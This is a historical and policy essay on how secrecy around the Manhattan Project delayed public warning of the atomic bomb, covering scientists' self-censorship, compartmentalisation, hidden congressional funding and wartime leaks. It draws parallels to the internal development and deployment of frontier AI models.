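# Secrecy in frontier technology development and how much warning the public gets

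## What warning means and how secrecy shortens it

Most Americans first learned that the atomic bomb existed on 6 August 1945, when President Harry Truman announced in the White House's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945) that an American aircraft had dropped one on Hiroshima sixteen hours earlier. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, had cost two billion dollars and had employed 125,000 people at the peak of construction, few of whom, Truman said, knew what they were producing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, “It is an Atomic Bomb”* (2006) dates the draft of the announcement to before Truman left for the Potsdam conference. Almost a year before Hiroshima, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had advised the Secretary of War that the public would need a detailed history of the work after the bomb's first use, according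 to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*.

Governments and companies have developed other powerful technologies in secret, leaving the public less time to debate, prepare or object. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem, because a small number of companies develop the most capable systems and largely decide when to tell anyone else. The atomic bomb is an imperfect guide to AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) supplies much of the history below, points out that AI systems are not weapons, that the world is not on the brink of total war, and that companies may do much of the work that states did in the 1940s. He therefore treats the bomb's history only as a source of hints about dangers and strategies.

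### Warning time

Four terms make it possible to compare programmes. *First success* is the earliest point at which developers know that the capability works, such as the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction or an AI model's first passing result on a demanding test. *Large effects* are consequences that people outside the programme feel on a wide scale. The *disclosure delay* runs from first success to the moment when someone credibly tells the public. *Warning time* runs from that disclosure to the large effects. It follows that

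warning time = (time from first success to large effects) − (disclosure delay)

Suppose, for illustration, that large effects arrive 24 months after the first success and that the developers wait 6 months before telling the public. The public then has 18 months of warning, and secrecy has used up a quarter of the available time. If the effects arrive after only 5 months, the same 6-month delay leaves no warning, and people learn of the capability from its effects a month before the planned announcement. We therefore can't judge whether six months of secrecy is long or short without knowing roughly how quickly a success leads to consequences.

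People may disagree about what counts as first success, but the choice does not change the warning time. Suppose a historian dates first success in the 24-month case ten months earlier, to a preliminary laboratory result. The interval grows to 34 months and the disclosure delay to 16, so the warning is still 18 months. The date does determine the most warning the developers could have given, which rises here from 24 months to 34, and the share of that time lost to secrecy rises with it. For the atomic bomb, first success could be the first reactor, which Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* dates to 2 December 1942, or the test explosion of July 1945. The developers could have given well over two years of warning from the first date or about three weeks from the second, but the American public received none.

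The other two dates do not cancel, so warning time depends on how they are defined. If a leak that few people believe counts as disclosure, warning time looks longer. If large effects build up gradually, as they well might with AI, there may be no single day when warning ends. Hiroshima is an unusually clear case in this respect. An early announcement might also change the interval, for instance by spurring rivals to hurry or legislators to intervene, and subtracting the dates cannot show which would happen.

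### Warning before anyone succeeds

The public can also know that a capability may be possible before anyone has achieved it. This is *anticipatory warning*, and attentive newspaper readers had it for the atomic bomb in 1939. The discovery that the uranium nucleus could split became public that January. In March and April, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published two papers in *Nature*, the second of which showed that each split released enough neutrons to set off more. On 29 April, the *New York Times* carried an article on the possibility that splitting uranium could cause very large explosions.

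A reader who remembered that article in 1945 would have been less surprised by Truman's announcement, but could hardly have prepared for it. Ord stresses that even physicists did not know the order of magnitude of the resources a bomb would require, or whether it would take years or decades. Anticipatory warning gives people a reason to think about a technology, but no indication of how long they have.

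The public has had a lot of this kind of warning about AI, much of it from the developers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects examples. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and researchers at Google DeepMind thought it plausible that AI would match humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030. These forecasts are public, whereas the Manhattan Project was kept secret. But they are easy to dismiss as salesmanship, and they do not reveal what AI a company already has.

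### Three kinds of secret

An *existence secret* conceals that a programme is under way. The United States lost one when Senator Edwin Johnson blurted out on television that the country had a hydrogen bomb project. The World History Encyclopedia's review of historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* mentions the episode.

A *feasibility secret* conceals that the goal is within reach. Ord describes the feasibility of atomic weapons as "just a single bit of information", yet one of the most important secrets of the programme. He uses auction theory to explain why. A government that paid for bomb research in the early 1940s was like a bidder in an auction where the losers must also pay, because if it committed too little, it lost the money and got no weapon. This uncertainty made governments reluctant to invest. Proof that somebody had succeeded removed much of the risk, and the Soviet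 Union scaled up its programme immediately after Hiroshima showed that a bomb could be built.

A *design secret* conceals how to reach the goal. Six days after Hiroshima, the US government issued an official account of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth (1945). It described the production of bomb material at some length but left out implosion, the technique of crushing a ball of plutonium with shaped explosives, on which one of the two types of bomb depended. In a foreword reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, warned that anyone who disclosed more without authorisation faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

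How much protection comes from keeping a design secret is open to dispute. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the physicist Hans Bethe held that the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no secrets but that the hydrogen bomb did. However, Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* recounts how Morland, a writer without a security clearance, later worked out the hydrogen bomb's design.

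For public warning, existence and feasibility matter far more than design. Citizens did not need to understand implosion to argue about whether their country should have an atomic bomb or how to control it. In his announcement, Truman revealed that the programme existed and that the bomb worked, but declined to divulge the technical processes. A government or company can in principle warn people fully while keeping its methods secret. Feasibility is harder to handle because, after a success, it is what the public most needs to know and also what a hesitating rival would most like to know.

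### Secret from whom

A programme's secret can leak to one audience while staying hidden from another. At least four audiences matter here: the public, the legislature, rivals, and insiders. The Soviets worked out in 1940 that the United States must be pursuing a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals. A foreign government therefore had an inkling of the project five years before most Americans did. The Soviet programme was itself rather badly hidden from its neighbours. Ord retells the story of the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov, who got lost on his way to the Moscow laboratory and asked some children for directions. One of them told him it was over the fence, where they were making the atomic bomb.

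Insiders also differ in how much they know. The Manhattan Project relied on *compartmentalisation*, giving each worker only the information the task required, which explains how so many people could build a weapon without knowing it. The scientists with a wider view did know. In the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *General Summary*, the last chapter of his account, Smyth wrote that the scientists debated the consequences vigorously and passed their conclusions to the highest authorities. He conceded that military security had left "no chance for the Congress or the people to debate such questions", though he thought that in a free country the people should decide them through their representatives.

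Each audience therefore has its own disclosure delay. A confidential briefing to a legislative committee shortens the legislature's delay but not the public's.

### Information that fails to warn

Publication warns people only if they receive the information, believe it, and can act on it. In the early history of the atomic bomb, warning sometimes failed even among officials and specialists who had every reason to pay attention.

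British scientists sent the Americans their MAUD report, then the most advanced analysis of how to make an atomic bomb. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The British programme learned of this only when one of its physicists, Mark Oliphant, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied. Published research could also go unnoticed. In 1940, American researchers reported in a prominent journal that they had created neptunium, which decays into plutonium. The Soviets noticed the article three years later, after their spies had alerted them to plutonium.

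In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack proposed that uranium nuclei might be splitting, but she offered no proof. Her idea met with disbelief, or at least indifference, and it took another four years to discover fission.

Smyth worried most about whether people could use what they read. In his preface he accepted that the average citizen could not be expected to understand how a bomb worked, and he wrote for the engineers and scientists who could explain it to everyone else. A technical document may satisfy a duty to disclose but still leave the public without a warning if nobody explains it to them.

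### From fission to a bomb

*Fission* occurs when a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, strikes a heavy nucleus and splits it into smaller parts, releasing energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split further nuclei, the result is a *chain reaction*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Chain reaction* defines the reaction as self-sustaining when fission releases at least as many neutrons as are lost through escape or absorption in material that does not split. A reactor in this state has achieved *criticality*.

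A nuclear chain reaction can grow very fast. If every fission causes two more, about seventy rounds are enough to multiply a single fission by more than twenty orders of magnitude, which is what it takes to split a useful proportion of the nuclei in a bomb. According to the Department of Energy, a controlled reaction produces heat and power, but an unchecked one can cause an enormous explosion.

Either uranium-235 or plutonium could fuel the bomb. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and engineers had to separate it, at vast expense, from the chemically identical uranium-238. They could also turn uranium-238 into plutonium inside a reactor and extract the plutonium chemically. The first reactor therefore tested the chain reaction and was also a step toward a plutonium bomb.

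### From training to release

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. To train one, a company runs a very large amount of text and other data through a neural network while an algorithm adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers until it predicts the data well. The company then trains the model on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers so that it learns to follow instructions and carry out work. Staff test versions of the model for useful and dangerous abilities, often before training has finished.

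A model may solve a difficult task on two attempts out of ten, then on five, then on nine, so its developers have to choose which result to treat as the first success. Nothing in this process corresponds neatly to criticality, the threshold at which a reactor's chain reaction sustains itself.

After testing, an AI model may enter *internal deployment*, which is its use inside the company that made it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Outsiders do not see this stage. Stix and colleagues forecast that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, and that some may never be released. They acknowledge that they had little evidence on current practice, and quote the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, on how little is publicly known about internal deployments. Writing code is one familiar use, and by 2024 Google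 was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI. Taken further, this becomes *AI research automation*, in which AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems. It could begin to have consequences before any customer uses the model.

Release, or external deployment, may mean access for everyone or only for selected customers. It need not coincide with disclosure. A company can announce a model months before releasing it, or release a model without mentioning one of its capabilities. The disclosure delay for an AI capability ends when the public credibly learns of that capability, regardless of when the product went on sale.

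## How atomic research disappeared from public view, 1939 to 1945

In the spring of 1939, physicists discussed uranium bombs in front of newspaper reporters. By the summer of 1940, American journals had stopped printing the most important results. The scientists arranged this themselves, without a government order, two years before the US Army took over the work. The Army then expanded their arrangement into a far larger system of secrecy.

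### What newspaper readers could know in 1939

In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs destroying the world's great cities. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects four decades of similar speculation, much of it from scientists. In 1903, the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that perhaps lacked only a detonator. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, grew tired of such talk. At the British Association's meeting in September 1933, which the press covered closely, he said that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy with the means and knowledge then available was talking "moonshine".

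Rutherford had good reason to doubt that atomic energy could be put to use. In the nuclear reactions physicists could then produce, so few of the particles they fired hit a nucleus that every experiment used far more energy than it released. The optimists assumed that someone would make these reactions more efficient. According to Badash and colleagues, nobody foresaw an entirely new phenomenon such as fission. A reader who trusted the best expert in 1933 would have been proved badly wrong within six years, even though the expert had described the existing science correctly.

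News of fission reached the United States in January 1939, and the first attempt to keep it quiet failed within a day. John Dunning's group at Columbia University confirmed the effect on 25 January, and his notebook for the 27th records an agreement to keep it "rigorously quiet" because of what it might mean internationally. But Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi had already described the discovery at a physics conference in Washington on the 26th, and a reporter who happened to be there put the news on the front page of the *Evening Star* on the 28th. In California, the physicist Luis Alvarez read about fission in a newspaper at the barber's and rushed out mid-haircut to tell his student.

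The press soon began writing about bombs. *Science News Letter*, a magazine for lay readers, seems to have printed the first article linking fission with explosives on 11 February, though it told readers to discount talk of blowing up the world. At the end of April, Bohr told a meeting of the American Physical Society that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy a laboratory and its surroundings for many miles. The *New York Times* covered the meeting under the headline "Vision earth rocked by isotope blast" (Badash and colleagues date the article to 30 April, Ord to 29 April). On 5 May William Laurence, a science writer at the same paper, ignored the more cautious estimates from the meeting and wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole a hundred miles wide. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist, had tried to calm people. He agreed that a lump a yard across would tear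 a very large hole in the landscape, but he thought this most unlikely, and he dismissed the destruction of the whole world as "eyewash".

Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that atomic weapons were conceivable, but that hardly anyone thought hard about the consequences. Nuclear physicists assumed that if anyone ever built a bomb, it would be the next generation. In the spring of 1939, Bohr reasoned that separating enough uranium-235 would take the entire efforts of a country. The public therefore had plenty of warning that a bomb was possible, but newspapers wildly exaggerated what one could do, and most experts would have told a worried reader not to expect one soon.

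### Szilard's first attempt at secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had wanted secrecy for years before there was much to hide. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructs his campaign in *Scientists with a secret*, using the physicists' papers and later interviews. Szilard wanted to prove Rutherford's "moonshine" remark wrong, and he thought of a chain reaction in an element that would release two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He applied for a British patent in 1934. Patents are normally public, so in 1936 he gave his to the Admiralty, which could keep it secret.

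In 1935 Szilard also proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent, and found secrecy alien to science. Ord judges that the patent had very little effect, since Britain recognised the importance of atomic weapons in 1939 without its help.

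The discovery of fission suggested that uranium might sustain the chain reaction Szilard had imagined. Around the beginning of February 1939 he asked Fermi to keep fission research quiet, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he thought unlikely, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

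By mid-March 1939, Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia had estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 15 March German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. The Columbia physicists nonetheless sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, met Fermi and pressed him to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality. After a long discussion he agreed to go along with the majority and arranged for the journal to delay printing.

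Szilard then learned that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had just reported in *Nature* that fission released neutrons. Fermi felt there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, on which the chain reaction depended. They left the decision to George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the group's affairs at Columbia.

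While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends tried to organise a pact. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a proposal. Scientists would still submit papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. The organisers' main remaining task was to get the French to agree.

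Weart gives several reasons for the French refusal. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. He and his colleagues expected industrial nuclear power long before any weapon, and they needed the credit for their discoveries to raise money for it. They could hardly believe that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. And manuscripts passing around four countries would probably reach Germany anyway. Science Service, an American news agency, had also mistakenly reported that the French result merely confirmed one from Washington, though the Washington group had seen only a harmless side effect. The French concluded that the secret was already leaking in America.

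In early April Joliot cabled that he would publish. Pegram decided secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers appeared as well. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, above the true figure of about 2.5.

Governments reacted to this paper much faster than the public did. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, physicists and chemists wrote separately to the education ministry and the War Office, and within a week of publication an official conference had decided to obtain all the uranium stocks in the country. Weart holds that Szilard's plan nearly succeeded, but that may be too generous. Two laboratories had found the neutrons independently within weeks of each other, so others would presumably have followed, although few had the equipment and the interest to do the experiment. A pact might have gained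 some months.

### How publication stopped in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany began to withhold their fission research. That June, Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee physicist in Birmingham, had hesitated to publish a paper on critical mass, the amount of material that a chain reaction needs. He went ahead because a chain reaction in ordinary uranium seemed so improbable. Less than a year later, in the spring of 1940, he and Otto Frisch calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, while earlier estimates had run to tons. They reported this in a secret memorandum to the British government instead of publishing it.

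The United States was still neutral, and its physicists published almost as freely as before. Szilard had by then helped bring the subject to President Franklin Roosevelt's attention through a letter signed by Albert Einstein, which Roosevelt received in October 1939. Roosevelt set up a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, and Szilard hoped it would also organise secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publishing, since they had not yet made their names. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting on 27 April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists might impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

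Szilard had already begun to withhold his own work. In February he finished a paper arguing that a nuclear reactor would very probably work, and asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication until further notice. In April he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

The next result that physicists withheld concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more readily. Carbon seemed the only practical choice, but it would work only if it absorbed hardly any neutrons. Anderson and Fermi measured the absorption and found it extremely small. When Szilard proposed keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had thought secrecy hopeless a year earlier, asked Fermi to keep it secret, and Fermi did.

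German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and gave up on it in favor of heavy water, a rare substance they never got enough of. Weart therefore thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans do not appear to have noticed.

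In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn, in several steps, into a new element, now called plutonium, that would itself undergo fission. Szilard saw, as Turner had not, that chemists could extract plutonium far more easily than uranium-235. He replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, and persuaded Turner to delay publication.

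But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley announcing the discovery of neptunium. The letter revealed the first step of Turner's process, though neither man had seen any connection between their work and a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped settle the argument over secrecy.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these private appeals into a system. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, and argued for censorship there. The council formed a committee on publications and put Breit in charge of its uranium subcommittee. Weart places this around the beginning of June 1940, but the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official US history, dates the committee's start to April.

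According to Smyth's official account, when an editor doubted whether a paper on fission should appear, he sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it among committee members and told the editor what they had decided. Papers they considered harmless were published. Breit offered authors good terms, since he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. As the German army overran France, Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such arrangement.

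Within a few weeks Breit had imposed what Weart calls total censorship on American fission research. Smyth's list of the subcommittee's members includes Briggs, the chairman of the government's uranium committee, so Weart's statement that the government did not participate is not quite right. But Breit had acted on his own initiative, and the editors cooperated voluntarily. When Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley discovered plutonium that December, it submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to a book review in Inference (2021). A physicist quoted in Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* wrote in 1946 that free research in nuclear physics had "ceased abruptly in 1941". He may have meant the research itself, which moved into secret programmes somewhat later than the papers disappeared.

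By the end of 1939 anyone could read that neutrons split uranium, that each split released more neutrons, and that uranium-235 was the isotope that mattered. These findings showed that a bomb was conceivable. The 1940 findings that showed it was practical went unpublished: that carbon would work in a reactor, that a reactor could make plutonium, and that a country could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. Public knowledge stopped at a point when most experts still thought a bomb unlikely in their lifetimes.

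Szilard and Breit wanted to keep these findings from Germany. Germans could read anything the *Physical Review* printed, so they could not do this without also keeping the findings from American citizens.

### The wartime system

The government took over gradually. In June 1940 the uranium committee came under the new National Defense Research Committee, whose rules required strict compartmentalisation, classification of sensitive material and security clearances for all employees. By the spring of 1942 the programme was signing contracts with industrial firms and would soon need tens of thousands of workers. Its leaders handed it to the Army, partly because they believed no other organisation could enforce secrecy as well in wartime.

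According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the secrecy was meant to keep the Axis powers ignorant of Allied interest in atomic weapons, to avoid provoking Germany into speeding up its own work or sending spies and saboteurs, and to allow the bomb to be used with maximum surprise. Surprising the enemy also required keeping the bomb secret from the public until it was used.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project from September 1942, applied compartmentalisation to elite scientists as well as labourers, but Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, resisted. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) reports that Oppenheimer argued that scientists could make technical progress only if they talked freely across specialities, and that he won the right to hold regular colloquia where the heads of the research divisions shared their problems. People outside this small circle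 knew very little. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose book Shapin was reviewing, guesses that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working towards an atomic weapon.

Groves was willing to make exceptions to the security rules when following them might slow the work. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project", even though an investigator had reported that Oppenheimer might still have Communist connections.

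Geography also helped keep the work secret. The Army put the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, where it forced about 1,200 residents to move. The Army's security staff eventually had eleven branch intelligence offices across the country and investigated more than 1,500 leaks and cases of loose talk.

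Nobody could hide building sites of this size from the local press. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Colonel Franklin Matthias, who was in charge at Hanford, got the newspapers to agree not to write about the site in return for his letting them know when the story broke. He kept his promise on the day of the Hiroshima bombing.

The government relied on the Office of Censorship to keep atomic research out of the national press. On 28 June 1943 its director, Byron Price, asked editors not to mention the production or use of "atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission, atomic splitting" or anything equivalent. Compliance was voluntary, as American newspapers censored themselves during the war. The drawback was that editors who had never thought about atomic energy now knew the government cared about it.

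Newspaper censorship was voluntary but could still feel compulsory. In 1945 the University of Chicago's student newspaper printed a profile of the physicist Arthur Compton, who directed the project's work there. Two military intelligence officers summoned the editor, Abe Krash, and told him that he had violated the regulations for newspapers. Krash thought the complaint was absurd, since anyone could see Fermi and Szilard having lunch in the university dining hall. He did not learn what they had been working on until the bombing of Hiroshima.

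### Paying for the bomb without telling Congress

The workforce peaked in June 1944 at 125,000, the figure Truman later announced, not counting several thousand military personnel. Ord calculates that this was almost one in every thousand people in the United States. Conditions were bad and workers kept leaving, so about 500,000 people passed through. They worked roughly 220,000 person-years, an average of little more than five months each. Most of them could have told a reporter only about the building site or the dials they worked on.

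The American programme spent $1.83 billion from the discovery of fission to the end of August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Oak Ridge accounted for 60% of the cost, Hanford for 20% and the Los Alamos laboratory for 4%. Two-thirds of the money went on construction. The total was huge for a single weapon, but it equalled about nine days of American war spending. In 1944, the most expensive year, the programme used only about 0.4% of national income. Bohr had overestimated the effort required, and a country at war could hide the cost of the bomb among its other spending.

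Most of the spending also came late. The first three years of government involvement cost $15 million, less than 1% of total spending. When journals stopped publishing atomic research in 1940, there was hardly any project for an outsider to notice. By the time there were factories, the scientific papers that might have explained them had been missing for two years.

Congress still had to approve the money. According to a memorandum that Robert Patterson (1945), the Under Secretary of War, wrote to his superior, the funds came from appropriations to the Army's Corps of Engineers and from a budget line called "Expediting Production", which existed to speed up war production in general. When the War Department needed more, officials met the House subcommittee on military appropriations in secret session and mentioned the project "in a general way" as the reason for the large requests. Patterson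 and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, testified off the record. The Secretary of War had told the Speaker and other House leaders of the project about a year earlier.

Patterson added that members of Congress had also heard a good deal from their constituents. With 120,000 people at work, many members knew that the Army was building something enormous, but not what it was for. Shapin reports that as success approached, Groves counted seven members whom officials had formally told about the atomic bomb. This is consistent with Patterson's account, because a subcommittee could learn that a secret project needed money without learning what it would produce.

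Keeping the bomb from Germany was only part of the reason for this secrecy. According to Shapin, the project's leaders also feared that politicians who knew too much might judge the bomb a waste of money and cut off the funds. This is a much weaker justification, because legislators are entitled to decide whether an expensive and uncertain programme deserves public money, and secrecy shielded the project from that decision.

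The structure of Congress made concealment easier. *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson investigated how the Manhattan Project escaped the notice of the legislators funding it. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, she says that leaders in the 1940s controlled legislation from the top, much as members complain their leaders do today. If a few leaders can get funding approved, officials need to confide only in them.

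Roosevelt did not tell his vice-president, Harry Truman, about the atomic bomb project. Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death made him president in April 1945, less than four months before he announced the bomb to the world. By then the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, probably knew about the project from his spies.

The table sets out when each group learned of the work and how much it knew.

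| Who | What they knew | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper readers | Splitting uranium might make a very powerful explosive | From early 1939 | Badash and colleagues |
| President Roosevelt | A uranium bomb was conceivable and deserved official attention | October 1939 | Badash and colleagues |
| Physicists close to the research | Carbon would work in a reactor, and a reactor could make plutonium | Spring 1940 | Weart |
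| Soviet officials | The United States must be working on a bomb | 1940 | Ord |
| Newspaper editors | The government wanted no mention of atomic energy | June 1943 | Atomic Heritage Foundation |
| House leaders | The project existed and needed secrecy | About 1944 | Patterson |
| House subcommittee on military appropriations | A secret project explained the Army's large requests | At intervals during the war | Patterson |
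| Seven members of Congress | The Army was building an atomic bomb | Before the first test | Shapin |
| Harry Truman | The Army was building an atomic bomb | After he became president in April 1945 | Shapin |
| Most project workers | Their own tasks, and the purpose only after Hiroshima | August 1945 | Atomic Heritage Foundation |
| The American public | The bomb existed, and the United States had used it | 6 August 1945 | Atomic Heritage Foundation |

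## Leaks from the Manhattan Project and who worked out the secret

After the war, the US Army presented the atomic bomb as the war's best-kept secret, and magazines repeated the claim. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reproduces one such article from the *Saturday Evening Post* of November 1945. The Army kept the bomb secret from Germany, Japan and most Americans until Hiroshima, but not from the Soviet Union. Throughout the war, scraps of information about the project also turned up in conversations, sermons, newspapers and fiction.

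### What the Army's investigators counted

In late 1944 Groves commissioned an internal history of the project, which fills thirty-six volumes. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History* page says only a handful of copies ever existed. The volume on intelligence and security became public in 2014. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, it records over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people. Counterintelligence agents also handled about 100 suspected cases of espionage, about 200 of sabotage and more than 1,000 general investigations of subversion.

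Most of the 1,500 leaks seem to have been accidents, and few resembled a modern leak to the press. When an employee broke secrecy rules, the Army usually reprimanded him, explained how the Espionage Act might apply and warned him not to do it again.

The investigators recorded about one leak for every 330 of the half a million people who passed through the project. That rate is low, but it includes only the leaks they discovered. The official history also claimed that prompt action had stopped spies from passing on any substantial amount of information, a claim Aftergood (2014) highlighted when the government released the page containing it. The claim was badly wrong, so the figures are a better guide to carelessness than to espionage.

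Some of the cases involved no secret information. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in minute quantities of uranium-235, adding that God's power was infinitely greater. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. The information in the pamphlet had already appeared in newspapers in 1939.

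The investigators pursued even trivial cases because Groves feared that an enemy spy network might piece the project together from stray phrases and names. According to the Nuclear Museum, every worker had to sign a pledge of silence, and the Army then ran a large propaganda campaign against "loose talk". Groves's fear was reasonable, since different people had already made different pieces of the secret public.

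### The Cleveland Press article

On 13 March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* printed an article titled "Forbidden City" by its columnist John Raper, who had just returned from a holiday in New Mexico. Wellerstein, who reprints the whole article, considers it the worst press leak of the project.

Raper named Los Alamos and described it as a guarded government town of 5,000 to 6,000 people on the site of a former boys' school. He identified Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge and summarised his career in physics. He had heard that no mechanic was allowed to finish a job before passing it to somebody else, which was an exaggerated but broadly correct account of the Army's compartmentalisation. He also reported stories of tremendous explosions, which may well have been real, because the laboratory had begun implosion experiments the previous summer.

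Raper got other details wrong. He put the town 53 miles almost due east of Santa Fe, when it was 35 miles to the northwest. He thought hardly anyone could leave without special permission and that residents had to stay until six months after the war, but many went into Santa Fe to shop.

Raper had no idea what the laboratory was for. He wrote that thousands of local people believed Oppenheimer was developing chemical weapons in case Hitler used poison gas, while others thought the work was on ordnance and explosives. Raper's favourite theory was a beam that would stop the engines of German aircraft. Near Los Alamos, drivers' motors and radios had supposedly cut out together and started again after 15 or 20 minutes. When Raper asked people whether they had heard this from the drivers themselves, they always said that a friend had told them.

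The article never mentioned atomic energy, but it was dangerous because a foreign intelligence officer could have combined its facts with other information. Even an officer who dismissed the beam would have had reason to investigate a large secret laboratory run by a well-known theoretical physicist, with explosions nearby.

Colonel Whitney Ashbridge, the military commander at Los Alamos, wrote to Groves five days later that his staff were "much perturbed". His security chief thought they could not have prevented the leak. Thousands of local construction workers had been to the site, and Raper had probably combined their gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*.

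Groves kept other newspapers from reprinting the article or following it up. *Time* magazine was planning a related piece about atom-smashing research on the West Coast, and the piece would have brought readers much closer to the truth, but the Office of Censorship stopped it. Groves also had Raper investigated and considered getting him drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

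The Axis powers do not seem to have made any use of the article. Wellerstein puts this partly down to luck.

### Other pieces of the secret

General Thomas Frazier, the Army officer who ran the military draft in Tennessee, had already spoken publicly about the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in late 1943. He said the works there were secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. He did not say what kind of weapon it was, but he gave a better idea of its importance than Raper did.

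In the same month as Raper's article, the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* published "Deadline", a short story by Cleve Cartmill about a bomb made from uranium-235. Army counterintelligence agents questioned Cartmill and his editor, John W. Campbell, who told them that the physics came from published work. Cartmill did not know that anyone was building such a bomb. Raper had found the laboratory but did not know its purpose, so someone who read both pieces would still have needed some reason to connect them.

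Groves worried more about a radio programme. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* reproduces a passage, apparently from his memoirs, about a network broadcast that discussed the possibility of an atomic explosion. The presenter was travelling and read the script from a small affiliated station, where apparently nobody had checked it against the censorship rules. The information came from a scientist outside the project who had some idea of what was going on. As far as Groves could discover, nobody took any particular interest in the broadcast.

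Shortly before Hiroshima, the Army's work on a new weapon involving atomic energy was something of an open secret among politicians and journalists in Washington. Officials had formally told very few legislators, but a rumour can spread widely without briefings. The journalists who had heard it did not print it, so it gave readers elsewhere no warning.

### Working it out from missing papers

Secrecy also revealed the project to people who noticed what had stopped appearing in print. The best known was Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without a neutron striking them.

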